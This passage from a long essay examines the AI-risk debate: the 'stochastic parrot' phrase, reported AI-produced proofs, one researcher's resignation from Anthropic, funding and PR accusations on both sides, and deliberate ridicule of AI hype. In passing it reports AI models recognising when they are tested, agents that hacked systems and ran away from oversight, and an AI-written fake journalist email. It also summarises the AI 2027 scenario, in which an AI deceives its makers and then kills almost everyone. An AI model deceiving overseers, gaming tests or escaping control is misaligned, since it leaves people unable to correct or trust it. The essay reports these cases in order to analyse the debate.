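Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, was by then the best-known person to apply the phrase to people. Shortly after his company released ChatGPT in late 2022, he posted "i am a stochastic parrot, and so r u". In *LLM?*, Tyson describes the post as a response to the 2021 paper. Altman gave no reason, but one could argue that people also learn to talk by copying and recombining what they hear, so if that makes a machine a parrot, people are parrots too, and the word doesn't identify anything the machine lacks.

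Bender answered this argument in WHYY's *Artificial voices sound like us*. People do reuse each other's phrases, she said, but "we're doing it because they're meaningful to us", and with something to communicate. Her reply is substantive because it identifies a difference that Altman's joke ignores. She added that reducing people to their observable behavior to rank a machine beside them devalues "what it means to be human". This moral objection would have force even if the comparison were accurate.

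Aaronson turned the phrase against AI's detractors more elaborately in November 2026, when he titled a blog post about a famous mathematical result *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*. Many readers missed the sarcasm and scolded him for demeaning the machines that had just produced the proof. People now use the phrase to insult either AI or the people who disparage it, and a reader without context can't tell which is meant.

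The phrase also draws abuse toward the people who coined it. *On Flocks* records an exchange between Bender and another critic of AI who had stopped using the phrase. Bender wrote that anyone who dropped it to avoid the "misogynistic vitriol" it triggers should examine the privilege that gave them the choice. Her complaint is a good reason not to let abusive people decide which words critics use, but it doesn't bear on whether the phrase describes current models well.

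### What the models went on to do

The result Aaronson was writing about is the hardest to reconcile with the prediction of failure. On November 20, 2026, he reported that the mathematician Levent Alpöge had used Anthropic's models to prove a more general version of the Riemann hypothesis. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, is that the number of primes below a given number n stays within roughly √n of what one would expect if each whole number x had a 1/ln(x) chance of being prime. The proof fills 17.4 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. AI had already proved a weaker result with most of the same consequences for number theory.

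This was one of many such results. *The Industrialization of Noise* (DeMillo and Lipton, 2026) says that on October 6 OpenAI had published 722 manuscripts with full or partial solutions to 372 open problems in seventeen branches of mathematics. The paper deplores the release.

Several predictions in the two papers have failed. Bender and Koller thought the octopus would need to memorize infinitely many pairs of messages and replies, because people always have new things to talk about. Models instead learned to respond to messages nobody had sent before. No one could have memorized a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, because there was none to copy. Readers can check the bear example by typing A's request into a current chatbot, which will suggest ways to use the sticks and probably warn against fighting. Bender and colleagues also asked whether research on ever larger language models had led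 the field "down the garden path". The systems that now prove theorems were developed from those models, with other kinds of training added.

The wording of the 2021 definition has also aged badly. It describes a model as "haphazardly" stitching together sequences it has observed. In one sense all writers stitch together old words, but a haphazard sequence of 17.4 million lines would not pass a proof checker.

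Lean accepts every valid move in a proof, including useless ones, so the model has to find the useful ones. A defender of the phrase could reply that the checker deserves the credit, because a parrot with a good enough filter would eventually produce a proof. But if a proof takes 100 steps, and each step has two valid moves, only one of which leads anywhere, someone choosing at random would find the whole route about once in 2^100 attempts, or roughly once in 10^30.

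Another defense is that mathematics is the manipulation of form. Bender and colleagues wrote that language models succeed only in tasks "that can be approached by manipulating linguistic form", and one can check a proof in Lean without knowing what a prime number is. This makes the sentence defensible but leaves it with little content. If the tasks a parrot can do include number theory at the highest level, a listener can't infer from the word "parrot" that any particular task is beyond it.

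The best defense of Bender and Koller's argument relies on the exceptions they made. Their argument covers programs that learn from text alone, whereas developers now also train models on images, on people's ratings of answers, and on code and proofs that a computer can check. Checked code is very close to the unit tests that Bender and Koller exempted. On this view, the bear and the proofs don't test their argument, because the models didn't learn from text alone, as the octopus did. That may be right, but people now apply the parrot label to today's chatbots. If the exceptions put those chatbots outside the 2020 argument, then the argument gives no reason to call them parrots.

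*LLMs are not stochastic parrots* (2026) comes closer to a fair test because it includes base models, which have been trained to predict text but not to act as assistants. The experiments set the meaning of an instruction against the wording most familiar from ordinary text. To give an invented example, a model learns that "up" now means "down" and has to complete a sentence about a balloon that has lost its gas. A model that followed only familiar patterns would ignore the new rule. Across three families of rules, the models shifted toward the answers that the meaning predicted, and at least one model clearly followed each rule, though familiar wording still pulled them strongly the other way. The preprint concludes that surface statistics can't fully explain the behavior, but does not claim to show understanding equal to a person's.

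A modest version of the prediction is still true, because models make mistakes. In *YAPOAI (Yet Another Post on AI)*, the mathematician Najib Idrissi (2026) says he uses them for everything from finding references to attempting proofs, and that they need considerable supervision. When one produces a promising argument, he asks two or three others to find the flaw and then reads it critically himself. He does not treat their agreement as a vote, for much the same reason that Goldman discounts experts who copy each other. But saying that models need checking is a much weaker claim than saying they cannot do the work, and mathematicians need checking too.

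### Meaning and the inside of a model

The proofs can't refute the claim that language models have no access to meaning. The person in Searle's room could hand out a proof of the Riemann hypothesis without understanding any of it. But because the claim is compatible with any performance, it can't be used to predict what AI will be unable to do.

In 2020, Bender and Koller discussed programs that had begun learning to translate from separate collections of text in two languages, with no matched sentences. They granted that if these programs became as accurate as ones that learned from matched translations, this would seem to contradict their conclusion. But they also suggested that accurate translation might not require understanding after all. Someone could likewise say that proving theorems, or anything else AI learns to do, doesn't require understanding.

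The claim also depends on what meaning is. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the parrot argument works only if meaning is a link between words and things outside the speaker's head. On a rival theory, distributional semantics, a word's meaning consists in its relations to other words, which are what language models learn. This theory has some plausibility, since most people who can use the word "quark" know it only through words such as "proton" and "particle". Bender and Koller would answer that words must eventually connect to something in the world, and that for people "quark" does, since physicists have detected quarks. Philosophers still disagree about what meaning is, and a mathematical proof won't settle the question.

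Interpretability research, which examines what happens inside a model, bears on a narrower statement in the 2021 paper, that a model's text is not grounded in "any model of the world". The review describes work by Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark, the physicist whose remark about extinction Gebru and Torres criticized. They found that Meta's Llama-2 represents places and times in an orderly way. In experiments of this type, researchers record a model's internal activity as it processes place names and look for a simple formula that turns the activity into latitude and longitude. They then try the formula on names they had held back. If it locates those places too, the model's internal activity contains something like a map.

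The review cautions that a model may contain a map without using it. An engineer could work out a car's speed from the trembling of its mirror, even though the trembling doesn't control the speed. To show that a model uses a representation, researchers have to alter it and see whether the output changes accordingly. Findings like Gurnee and Tegmark's are therefore fairly good evidence against the claim that language models have no model of the world. They are little evidence that a model intends to communicate anything, which was central to Bender and Koller's definition. The octopus could have drawn an accurate chart of both islands from the messages without wanting to tell A anything.

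DeMillo and Lipton ask whether readers understand a proof, rather than whether the machine does. In 1979 they and Alan Perlis argued that a theorem becomes accepted only after people have read, criticized and absorbed its proof. Their new paper, dated two days before the announcement about the Riemann hypothesis, calls OpenAI's release "industrial pollution" and says the company "carpet-bombed" mathematicians. They object that people have only so much attention and can't digest hundreds of unreadable proofs at once. One can accept this objection and still believe that the Riemann hypothesis is true. Aaronson, who was delighted by the Riemann proof, agrees that mathematicians will be satisfied only when they can reconstruct its ideas for themselves, and he expects that to take years.

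### Harm without failure

Some of the strongest opponents of language models no longer doubt that the models work. *In defense of stochastic parrots* concedes in its subtitle that they are useful "and that's the problem". In *On proof and progress in mathematics in the age of generative LLMs* (2026), Andrew Ng, a doctoral student in Bonn and not the AI entrepreneur of the same name, opposes using language models because of the water and electricity they consume, the people and wildlife that data centers displace, and the conduct of the companies that make them. Idrissi uses the models heavily and is "extremely concerned" about their environmental, economic and political effects.

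These complaints don't weaken when a model proves a theorem, and some get stronger. A more capable model will probably sell better and require more data centers, and a model that writes convincingly is more useful to a propagandist. Each claim of harm still needs its own current evidence. An emissions estimate from before 2021 doesn't show a chatbot's climate impact in 2026, and researchers have to measure a model's bias again whenever its training changes.

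*Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning* (2026) argues that the parrot metaphor has reached its limits, because models that reason step by step gain information from their own output and parrots do not. It adds that picturing the models as parrots might weaken the demand for regulating them. It still agrees with Bender and colleagues that even advanced models are not bound to the truth of what they produce.

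### How the authors restate it

Bender has not withdrawn the phrase, but she has narrowed it. In June 2026, *IEEE Spectrum* interviewed her for the paper's fifth anniversary. According to Ainauten's summary, *Emily Bender Sets the Record Straight on "Stochastic Parrots"*, she said that the phrase only ever referred to language models that generate text, not to all AI, and that it was not an insult. The paper supports her first claim. Her second is harder to assess, because the paper used the phrase to explain something and applied it to machines, but the word "haphazardly" was hardly neutral. Although she denies that the phrase was an insult, she and the sociologist Alex Hanna have defended mocking AI hype.

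In slides for a talk, Bender (2025) summed up the paper's concerns as environmental costs, financial costs, bad data, the reproduction of oppression, and text that misleads people. The list is faithful to most of the paper and contains no prediction that models will fail at anything. It omits the section on the garden path, the part of the paper that has held up worst. The next slide reads, "But how do I know that you're not just a stochastic parrot?", and leads into definitions of dehumanization. She developed that theme in a February 2026 lecture, *Resisting Dehumanization in the Age of "AI"*, where she listed comparing people to computers among the ways the AI industry dehumanizes them.

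Bender has also defended her view in person. In *Parrots vs. Sparks*, a public debate held by the Computer History Museum in 2025, she argued over whether chatbots understand with Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI, who led a 2023 paper that reported "sparks" of general intelligence in a language model. A novice can learn more from a debate like this than from Altman's post, because each speaker has to respond to the other.

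Gebru has kept to the claim about harm. In *The real danger of AI (w/ Timnit Gebru)*, Duran (2026) introduces a podcast on which Gebru explained what language models are and described the environmental damage done by data centers, which she considers largely unnecessary. Duran also credits her with exposing the "cult-like behavior" of technology executives, applying Andreessen's word "cult" to people like him.

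Other writers have kept the paper's concern with responsibility but dropped the argument over whether language models understand what they write. *When Does an Interpretation Count as Established?* (2026) calls the parrot critique necessary but insufficient for the long research reports that AI now writes. Even if the model understood every word, a reader of such a report would need to know how the AI selected its sources and who will answer for the report's judgments. The 2021 paper made a similar point in a footnote, asking whether a system, or the organization deploying it, is accountable for the truth of its output.

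In *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Bender argues that "AI" has never named a coherent set of technologies, and classes language models among machines for generating synthetic media. In *How to talk about "AI" without adding to the anthropomorphization*, Bender and Inie (2026) recommend describing systems by what people build and use them to do, and avoiding grand metaphors about thought, though they admit that the substitutes can be clumsy. Their advice doesn't strictly rule out "parrot", which is not a grand metaphor, but "a program that generates text" would serve their purpose better and would be hard to use as a taunt.

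## Attacks on credentials, intelligence and motives

Many attacks in the AI dispute are aimed at named people, whereas the word "parrot" belittles people only indirectly. One target, in September 2026, was Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher who resigned from Anthropic and warned that AI companies were endangering everyone. Within days, people had cast doubt on his experience, his sincerity and his friends, and a few had responded to his warning.

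### What Coxon claimed

Coxon announced his resignation on X on September 8. He wrote that the people building AI earnestly believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade" and that this was "not a marketing stunt". *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (Nolan, 2026) reports that he accused both Anthropic and OpenAI, his previous employer, of acting irresponsibly. He said OpenAI's staff "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes", while Anthropic's staff understood the danger but were "locked in a race to get there first". SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic researcher’s resignation sparks broad AI safety discussion* (2026) quotes his forecast of superhuman systems that can "hack anything" and "acquire real power and resources".

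Coxon was well placed to report what people in the industry believe, and readers don't have to trust him on that point because two colleagues confirmed it under their own names. Hubinger wrote that "Jacob is correct here". Samuel Marks, who leads Anthropic's Cognitive Oversight team, added that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". Their agreement shows that they share Coxon's fear, but it doesn't show that his forecast of AI killing people is correct.

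Goldman's categories of credentials and interests help to sort the remarks people made about Coxon.

| Remark about Coxon | Goldman's category | What it could tell a novice |
|---|---|---|
| He spent only a few months at Anthropic | Credentials | How much he saw of that company's decisions |
| He worked on training AI models for three years | Credentials | Whether he understands the technology |
| He is a "doomlord" | None | Nothing |
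| He gave up shares in Anthropic but owns some in OpenAI | Interests | Whether he is sincere |
| A donor to AI safety reportedly gave him a scholarship | Interests | Whether he was worried before he took the job |
| His early supporters reportedly share donors with AI companies | Interests | How far to trust the supporters |

### His experience

Tenbarge (2026), in *I don’t believe AI will kill us all*, wrote that Coxon had reportedly worked at Anthropic for "a grand total of about six weeks (or at most a few months)". Coxon said he had worked there for four months, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Ball called Coxon a "junior researcher" and suggested that he and Hubinger might be "mere foot soldiers". That is an odd description of Hubinger, who leads a research area.

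Coxon's short stay limited what he could learn about how Anthropic makes decisions. He told Axios that he had not seen the company compromise safety to outlast its competitors, which is more useful to his critics than the length of his stay. He was worried about what the pressure to race would make it do later. His charge of irresponsibility therefore rests on the company's decision to race at all, and readers can judge that decision without knowing how long he worked there.

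Coxon's technical record is hard to fault. He joined OpenAI in 2023 and worked on GPT-4o, one of its main models. In *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook*, Goertzel (2026) attacks him at length but grants that he won a silver medal for Britain at the International Mathematical Olympiad, studied mathematics at Cambridge and "knows what he's doing". This praise is more credible because it comes from an opponent who has spent much of his career trying to build AGI.

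The jokes about Coxon were less informative. Gizmodo's *AI Doomlord Jacob Coxon's Media Tour Has Begun* said that his warning was best heard from someone at a campfire with a flashlight under their chin. The article also fairly summarized his main argument, that racing could produce an AI nobody can control, and pointed out that he had revealed no secrets. When the journalist Taylor Lorenz accused him of "doomer posting", Coxon told *Time* that the word "doomer" was "kind of insane", because the heads of the companies had said similar things in public. That is a fair reply to someone who thinks only cranks hold his view, but it doesn't show that the company heads are right.

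### His motives

People often suspect that those who leave AI companies with a warning are really advertising the technology. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public at a valuation that could approach $2 trillion, so the suspicion was reasonable.

A financial motive fits Coxon badly. He left two months before his Anthropic shares vested, and someone who wanted to profit from them would have waited. He still owns shares in OpenAI, which might rise if alarming talk makes AI look valuable, but he was asking for changes that would probably slow both companies down. He may gain in other ways, since he told *Wired* that he might produce "independent commentary", and his famous resignation will make that easier. On balance, the lost shares are fairly good evidence that he meant what he wrote.

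Goertzel accepts that Coxon's fear is heartfelt but objects to how the press told his story. Reporters described a programmer who was frightened by his own work, while Goertzel says Coxon belonged to effective altruism first. In 2021, Coxon was a fellow at Newspeak House, a London "college of political technology" that has reportedly taken money from effective altruist funds. In 2022, according to the Capital Research Center, a conservative group that investigates donors, he received a $20,159 scholarship from the foundation of Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. Goertzel admits that the exact figure is "online gossip at this point".

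If this history is right, a novice should give Coxon's testimony less weight. An engineer who joins an AI company without worries and leaves frightened has probably seen something frightening there, but one who was already frightened might have left frightened whatever he saw. The same applies to the testimony of Hubinger and Marks, who presumably chose to work on safety because they were already concerned. Observations that others can check don't lose weight in this way. Coxon told Axios that models now know when people are testing them, which he called "just a daily fact of working with these AIs". Researchers at other companies can confirm or deny that without knowing who paid for his studies.

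### The alleged psy op

Other critics thought the affair was planned. Parker Thayer, a researcher, called it the start of a "VERY sophisticated and well-funded PR operation" to help Democrats "regulate AI into oblivion". Elon Musk replied that the groundwork for "this psy op (for lack of a better term)" had been under way for a long time. *Welcome to the AI doom wars* (Ough, 2026) sets out Thayer's evidence. AI risk proponents' accounts spread Coxon's post in the minutes after it appeared, when X's algorithm determines how widely to show a post. Thayer said these people belonged to the same funding networks as the AI companies. One network distributes Moskovitz's money through the grantmaker Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. Another gets some of its money from Jaan Tallinn, a founder of Skype. Both men have invested in Anthropic.

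The quick reposts are weak evidence of a plan, because people who worry about AI would share such a thread anyway. Suppose the chance of reposts within minutes is 95 percent if a publicist arranged them and 80 percent if nobody did. The reposts then multiply the odds of a plan by 95/80, or about 1.2.

The motive in Thayer's account is also doubtful. Investors in Anthropic would lose a great deal if Democrats regulated AI out of existence, and Bernie Sanders's proposal to ban superintelligence would hurt Anthropic more than a small competitor. They might well want rules that only a rich company can afford to follow, and many critics prefer this version of the theory. Moskovitz and Tallinn say they invested to steer a company that promised to be more careful than OpenAI, and that motive is at least consistent with paying people to warn about AI.

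Better evidence of planning came later. SmokingJoe (2026), *Former Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon became a media superstar*, is a post on the forum Free Republic that copies an announcement by the online magazine Pirate Wires. Citing unnamed sources, Pirate Wires said DEY., a public relations firm with many clients in AI safety, had been booking Coxon's interviews, although he had insisted he was not working with any third party. One source said the firm had also booked Nate Soares, who leads Yudkowsky's research institute, for interviews that overlapped with Coxon's announcement.

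Hiring a publicist is ordinary, and Coxon had plainly prepared, since he gave *The Wall Street Journal* the story before he posted. A false denial would be more serious. Anderson counts dishonesty against a witness, and a novice convinced that Coxon had lied about the firm should give less weight to anything that depends on his word, but not to Hubinger's and Marks's statements.

The Daily Wire, a conservative outlet, declared, "This was an op", but said people should take the concerns seriously even if those who raised them had bad motives. Thayer missed this distinction between motives and concerns. Musk seems to agree with the outlet in practice, since he backed Amodei's call to slow AI development that month.

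### The counter-accusation

Johnston (2026), in *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, concluded that the accusation of running a paid campaign "fits the accusers just as much as it fits their targets". He used AI tools to collect more than 10,000 posts from X and identified dozens of accounts that attacked people who warn about AI. He sorted their posts into nine lines of attack, such as calling effective altruism a "doomer cult" or tying AI safety to the "woke left". All nine became much more common right after Coxon resigned. Many of the busiest accounts had ties to the White House, Marc Andreessen's firm Andreessen Horowitz, or political groups that the AI industry supports.

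He acknowledges evidence against his argument, noting that many well-funded groups do promote AI safety and naming critics with no known link to the industry, including some on the left who dismiss the fears as hype. But his evidence of timing has the same weakness as Thayer's. People who dislike AI safety would have posted more about it during the week when many people were discussing Coxon, even if nobody coordinated them. He also found the accounts by searching for the attacks, so his sample can show who made them but not how unusual their behavior was.

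There is firmer evidence that industry money has paid for deception. Leading the Future, a political fund that opposes strict regulation of AI, has a sister organization called Build American AI. In April, Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, received an interview request from a "Michael Chen", who claimed to report for a news site. Plagiarism Today's *AI-Generated News Site Tied to PR Firm* (2026) reports that Calvin passed the email to Johnston, who concluded that an AI had probably written it. Obsolete reports that Johnston then caught Build American AI paying a contractor that used invented journalists like Chen to smear the industry's critics. Leading the Future said that a vendor had used the site without the fund's knowledge and that the fund had ended the arrangement.

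Lorenz and Johnston later connected Build American AI to two X accounts that appeared to be enemies, "Doomers are dumb" and "John Doomer". "John Doomer" pretended to be a frightened opponent of AI and posted a picture of an assault rifle. A reader who came across the account would have taken it as evidence of how AI risk proponents behave. An insult is evidence about a camp only if a member of that camp wrote it, and novices often can't tell who is behind a social media post.

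Lorenz's case also shows the risk of guessing at motives. Marketers for Build American AI offered her money to spread its message about the dangers of Chinese AI, and she exposed the scheme in *Wired*. But because she had mocked Coxon as a doomer, a suspicious proponent might have assumed that the industry was paying her.

### Who pays the accusers

Nearly everyone who accused someone else of having an interest in this dispute has one too.

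| Who | What they said | Their own interest |
|---|---|---|
| Musk | Coxon's thread was part of a "psy op" | Owns an AI company that competes with Anthropic and OpenAI |
| Goertzel | Effective altruists orchestrated the publicity | Has long worked on building AGI |
| Allies of Leading the Future | AI safety is an extremist cause | The fund's donors include AI investors and a founder of OpenAI |
| Johnston | Industry figures drove the backlash | Works for the Midas Project, which investigates AI companies |

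The political fund Leading the Future began with more than $100 million from Andreessen Horowitz, the investor Ron Conway and OpenAI president Greg Brockman, according to *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026). Brockman contributed $25 million. OpenAI says he acts in a personal capacity and that the company has given the fund nothing. By October 2026, the fund had gone a whole quarter without a new donation, while political funds that support AI safety had become a major force.

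The safety side also has a lot of money, and its critics sometimes make the amount look larger. *The $43 Billion Machine*, a report from the conservative advocacy group Bull Moose Project, describes a "$43 billion pipeline" from AI safety donors to left-leaning causes. By its own figures, $5.9 billion has been distributed and $37.8 billion has been promised, so about 86 percent of the total has not yet been spent. The report also says that 99.8 percent of the donors' political giving, more than $611 million, went to Democrats. That supports Thayer's suspicion of partisanship, though supporting Democrats doesn't make the donors wrong about AI.

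Some of AI safety's future income depends on the companies it criticizes. Stan (2026) reports in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that Coefficient Giving funds Redwood Research, the nonprofit that investigated OpenAI's runaway agents, and that the next $40 billion a year depends on two companies going public. Donors who plan to give away Anthropic shares can do more good, in their view, if Anthropic prospers. This could make safety groups too gentle with AI companies, which is nearly the opposite of what Thayer alleged.

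Both sides also pay people to make videos. Marketers for Build American AI offered influencers deals such as $5,000 for one TikTok video. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that the Future of Life Institute has funded 30 projects about AI safety and plans to spend $100,000 a month. Viewers deserve to know about such payments, and creators who disclose them give less cause for complaint.

In October 2025 David Sacks accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fearmongering", meaning that it frightened people to get rules that would suit it. The investor Reid Hoffman defended Anthropic as "one of the good guys" and disclosed that his own firm had invested in it. Fortune (2025) reports that Sacks then called Hoffman the leading funder of "dirty tricks against President Trump". Hoffman's investment is a reason to discount his praise, and by disclosing it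 he let readers do so. His politics have no bearing on whether Anthropic was seeking favorable rules.

Alexander gives the best answer to the theory that AI companies invented the danger for profit. He points out that their leaders feared it before they had anything to sell. Amodei had no job in technology when he debated strategy with Yudkowsky in 2013. In 2017, as an employee of OpenAI, he told an interviewer that he hoped competing organizations could learn to cooperate on safety. A profit motive can't explain a belief that came before it, but it can still influence what someone does about the belief. A sincere company head might, for example, favor rules that happen to burden competitors. Alexander himself insinuates a motive when he remarks that LeCun, who isn't worried, runs a $3 billion AI company, but LeCun's doubts are also older than his company.

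### Replies to what he said

Some critics did respond to Coxon's claims. Forlini (2026) complained in *Fortune* that he left readers anxious without telling them what to do. This is a fair criticism, though a public warning can be useful without a plan. Tenbarge made a stronger objection in a sarcastic parenthesis, writing that AI would kill everyone "via, of course, unspecified means". A proponent who wants to persuade her should describe how it might happen.

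The fullest reply came from Cal Newport, a computer scientist and writer, in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*. He explains that the systems behind the summer's hacking were ordinary programs running a loop. The program sends its goal and situation to a language model, carries out the step the model suggests, records what happened and repeats. Millions of software developers safely use such programs, known as agents. Newport argues that the dangerous ones had hacking tools, a model that would answer forbidden questions, few limits on what they could do, and days to work without supervision. He thinks companies could stop developing that type and lose almost no revenue. He doubts that agents built on language models can become superintelligent on their own, because their abilities are too uneven.

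Newport's argument is specific enough for a novice to work with and for proponents to dispute. Proponents can ask whether businesses will be content with agents that need constant supervision, since a program that works alone for days is worth more. They can also ask whether the danger would stay within one type of agent as the underlying models improve.

Newport calls the engineers' statements "deranged" and says the companies hope to "summon the digital deity of superintelligent AI". His title is also unfair, because Hubinger and Marks warned of deaths and threatened nobody. He writes that they declared no interest in stopping, but that declaration does not appear in the posts he quotes. Newport is close to Coxon on policy, since he wants the companies to stop racing and suggests that Congress should act, but someone who read only the insults would think he and Coxon were complete opponents.

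### Older insults

Each camp was insulting the other's intelligence long before Coxon. In July 2017 Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, called people who spread doomsday scenarios about AI "pretty irresponsible". Musk, then among the most famous people warning of the danger, answered on Twitter that he had discussed it with Zuckerberg, whose "understanding of the subject is limited". Musk didn't say what Zuckerberg had misunderstood, so no one could correct the mistake or show that there was none.

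In April 2022 Altman posted, "Give me the confidence of a mediocre deep learning skeptic". He named nobody, but a month earlier the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus had published an essay arguing that deep learning, the method behind current AI, was hitting a wall. The joke was about people who doubted AI's abilities, not its dangers. Marcus has since called for a boycott of Anthropic's and OpenAI's consumer products. Altman might have had good grounds for thinking the skeptics overconfident. A list of their failed predictions would have shown their overconfidence and counted as evidence under Goldman's heading of track records.

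Opponents of Yudkowsky often mock him for his lack of formal education, since he attended neither high school nor college. Unlike Altman's joke, this mockery refers to a fact that Goldman would let a novice consider. A novice who knew nothing else about Yudkowsky and a professor of computer science would do better to trust the professor. But the missing degrees matter less where people with excellent credentials, such as Hinton and Bengio, have reached a similar conclusion than where Yudkowsky stands nearly alone. Hinton estimates a far lower risk, so his Nobel Prize doesn't support Yudkowsky's near certainty.

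People without credentials are sometimes right when the experts are wrong. Avitabile and Demichelis cite the Vajont dam in northeast Italy, where residents warned scientists that the valley's slopes were unstable. The scientists disregarded them, and in 1963 a landslide killed almost 2,000 people. The residents had no geology degrees, but they knew the valley. Anyone defending Yudkowsky this way has to say what he knows that the professors don't.

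### Experts outside their field

Credentials also lose their value when the person who holds them moves to another field. The philosopher Nathan Ballantyne's 2019 paper "Epistemic Trespassing" describes experts who pass judgment in fields where they lack the necessary evidence or skill. One of his examples is the chemist Linus Pauling, who won two Nobel Prizes and then promoted large doses of vitamin C as a cancer treatment. Trespassers are hard for a novice to spot because their credentials are real and they are used to being right.

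Each side in the dispute over AI risk can accuse the other of speaking outside its expertise. Ball objects that reporters assumed the people who make AI must know best what it will do to humanity. He has a point, since designing a neural network doesn't teach anyone how governments respond to a crisis or how an engineered virus spreads. People who warn of AI risk can answer that Ball is a science writer, and that a linguist or a venture capitalist is no better placed to say that a machine will stay under control.

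Whether AI could cause human extinction is what Ballantyne calls a hybridized question, one that needs evidence from several fields. Computer scientists know how the systems learn, security researchers how they might break out, biologists what a pathogen can do, and political scientists whether rival states could agree to stop. Everyone who answers the whole question is trespassing on someone else's field, so accusing people of trespassing lowers confidence in all of them and favors neither side. The accusation would settle more if AI catastrophe were an established field with its own tested methods and a record of correct predictions. When an astronomer disputes a diagnosis, for example, doctors are clearly the relevant experts.

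Credentials are more useful to a novice who divides the question into parts and considers who has expertise on each. Coxon has expertise on how companies train their models, and Newport on how an agent's program works, but neither has special authority on how many people an engineered disease would kill. An expert may also show that knowledge from one field applies to another, as Andrea Crisanti did when Claudio Borghi dismissed him as a mosquito expert.

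Crisanti argued that his knowledge applied to any epidemic, "whether it is malaria, cholera or influenza", rather than reciting his titles or asking what a politician knew about epidemics. Avitabile and Demichelis note that an expert who gives a reason also risks contradiction. A viewer could ask an epidemiologist whether a disease carried by mosquitoes behaves like one that passes between people through the air. If the answer was no, Crisanti's defense would fail, and viewers would know which claim was wrong.

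AI researchers can respond in the same way when accused of speaking outside their field. Suppose a critic tells a computer scientist that she knows about software but not about extinction. She might reply that her claim is about software, because she is saying only that operators may be unable to shut down a program that has copied itself to thousands of machines. She makes no claim about how many people would die. The critic can then ask a security researcher whether such a program could be shut down.

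## Mockery as a deliberate method

Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna mock claims about AI on purpose and have explained why, whereas many of the jokes about Jacob Coxon were probably spontaneous. They call their method "ridicule as praxis" (praxis means putting theory into practice). They use it in their podcast, *Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000*, which reached its 78th episode in May 2026, and in a milder form in their book, *The AI Con* (2025).

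### What the ridicule is for

The podcast grew out of a group chat in which Bender, Hanna and a few colleagues scoffed at bad writing about AI. In 2022 Margaret Mitchell suggested giving the longest pieces a running commentary of jokes, as the television show *Mystery Science Theater 3000* did with terrible science fiction films. Bender then came across a Google researcher's blog post that would take an hour to read, and the thought of rebutting it paragraph by paragraph exhausted her. She and Hanna went through it on a live stream instead, which they expected to take about an hour but took three sessions.

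Ridicule appealed to them partly because it is quick. In an interview with Hendrix (2023), *Your Guides Through the Hellscape of AI Hype*, Bender repeated a journalist's remark that many people get paid to produce AI hype but nobody gets paid to combat it. A joke lets two unpaid critics respond to far more material than they could rebut in full, though it is just as easy to make about a sound document as about a bad one.

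Bender and Hanna give several purposes for the jokes. Each episode of their podcast opens with a promise of catharsis, and Bender has said that the podcast shows people who doubt the hype that they are not alone. In *Recognizing AI Hype and How People Can Fight Back*, on the radio show This Is Hell!, they said that ridicule points out that the emperor has no clothes and that the technology is "mid", meaning mediocre. They also want to dispel the sense that artificial general intelligence is bound to arrive. People who think something will happen whatever they do have little reason to oppose it, and ridicule may remind them that its arrival is only a prediction.

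In the story of the emperor's new clothes, everyone could see that the emperor was naked, but each person kept quiet because the others did. A joke can likewise help people who privately doubt a sales pitch by showing them that others doubt it too. Mockery should therefore work against claims that listeners can check for themselves, such as the claim that a chatbot writes good poetry. But listeners can't check whether a machine built in 2030 will obey its operators. If an audience laughs at the fear that it won't, a listener learns only what the audience believes.

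Bender and Hanna mock people who promote AI as well as people who fear it. They think both camps credit software with a mind it doesn't have. The sixth chapter of their book is meant to explain "AI Doomers, AI Boosters, and Why None of That Makes Sense". My Podcast Data's *Explore every episode of the podcast Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000* lists an episode on Reid Hoffman's optimistic book *Superagency* and another on a video in which Sam Altman announced a merger with a design firm.

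Bender and Hanna's book usually backs its jokes with arguments. The British jacket has "LOL" as the answer to whether AI will replace all our jobs, but inside they argue that AI will make many jobs worse without replacing the people who do them. They also mock P(doom). In late 2023 Senator Chuck Schumer opened a forum on AI by asking the guests for their P(doom), and the answers ranged from 0 to 90 percent. Bender and Hanna call the notation "mathy-looking" and the estimates fantasy. They have a point, because a number written like a measurement suggests data that nobody has. A proponent could answer that people sensibly give odds on wars and elections without much data either.

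They then write that doom by technology is already very likely for some residents of Detroit, where police arrested Robert Williams in front of his young daughters after facial recognition software wrongly matched him to a thief. The comparison is a bitter play on the word "doom" and a fair complaint about how senators spend their time, but it has no bearing on whether Schumer's guests were right about extinction.

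Bender's most useful advice contains no jokes. In Hendrix (2025), *Taking on the AI Con*, she suggests asking what a system's input and output are, and whether anyone could work out the output from the input. A recording of speech contains enough information to produce a transcript, but a photograph of a face doesn't show whether the person is a criminal, so a program that claims to detect criminals from photographs can't work. She then suggests asking how the developers tested the system, who benefits and who might be harmed. A novice can ask all these questions without knowing how the system works.

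### An hour with *AI 2027*

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a month-by-month story about how superhuman AI might arrive. In it, a fictional American company called OpenBrain builds a series of AI agents, each of which speeds up research on the next. Agent-4 turns out to be deceiving its makers, and a committee votes six to four to keep using it. In one ending, its successors kill almost everyone with a biological weapon. In the other, OpenBrain slows down, brings in outside researchers and catches Agent-4 lying.

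Bender and Hanna went through the scenario less than three weeks later in *AGI* (2025), the 56th episode of their podcast. The scenario's introduction invites critics to state their disagreements publicly so that people can judge years later who was right. Hanna summed this up as "debate me, bro" and said she didn't want to debate people whose every assumption might be "absolutely batshit". Bender agreed: "We're gonna ridicule them, is what we're gonna do."

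Turning down a debate is reasonable. Nobody has to respond to every long document, and Bender had debated Sébastien Bubeck in public only weeks before. But when critics answer a forecast that gives dates with predictions of their own, novices can compare the two track records.

The transcript contains roughly 40 jokes and jeers about the scenario and its authors, and about a third come with a reason. Another listener might get a different total, because some remarks are half joke and half complaint.

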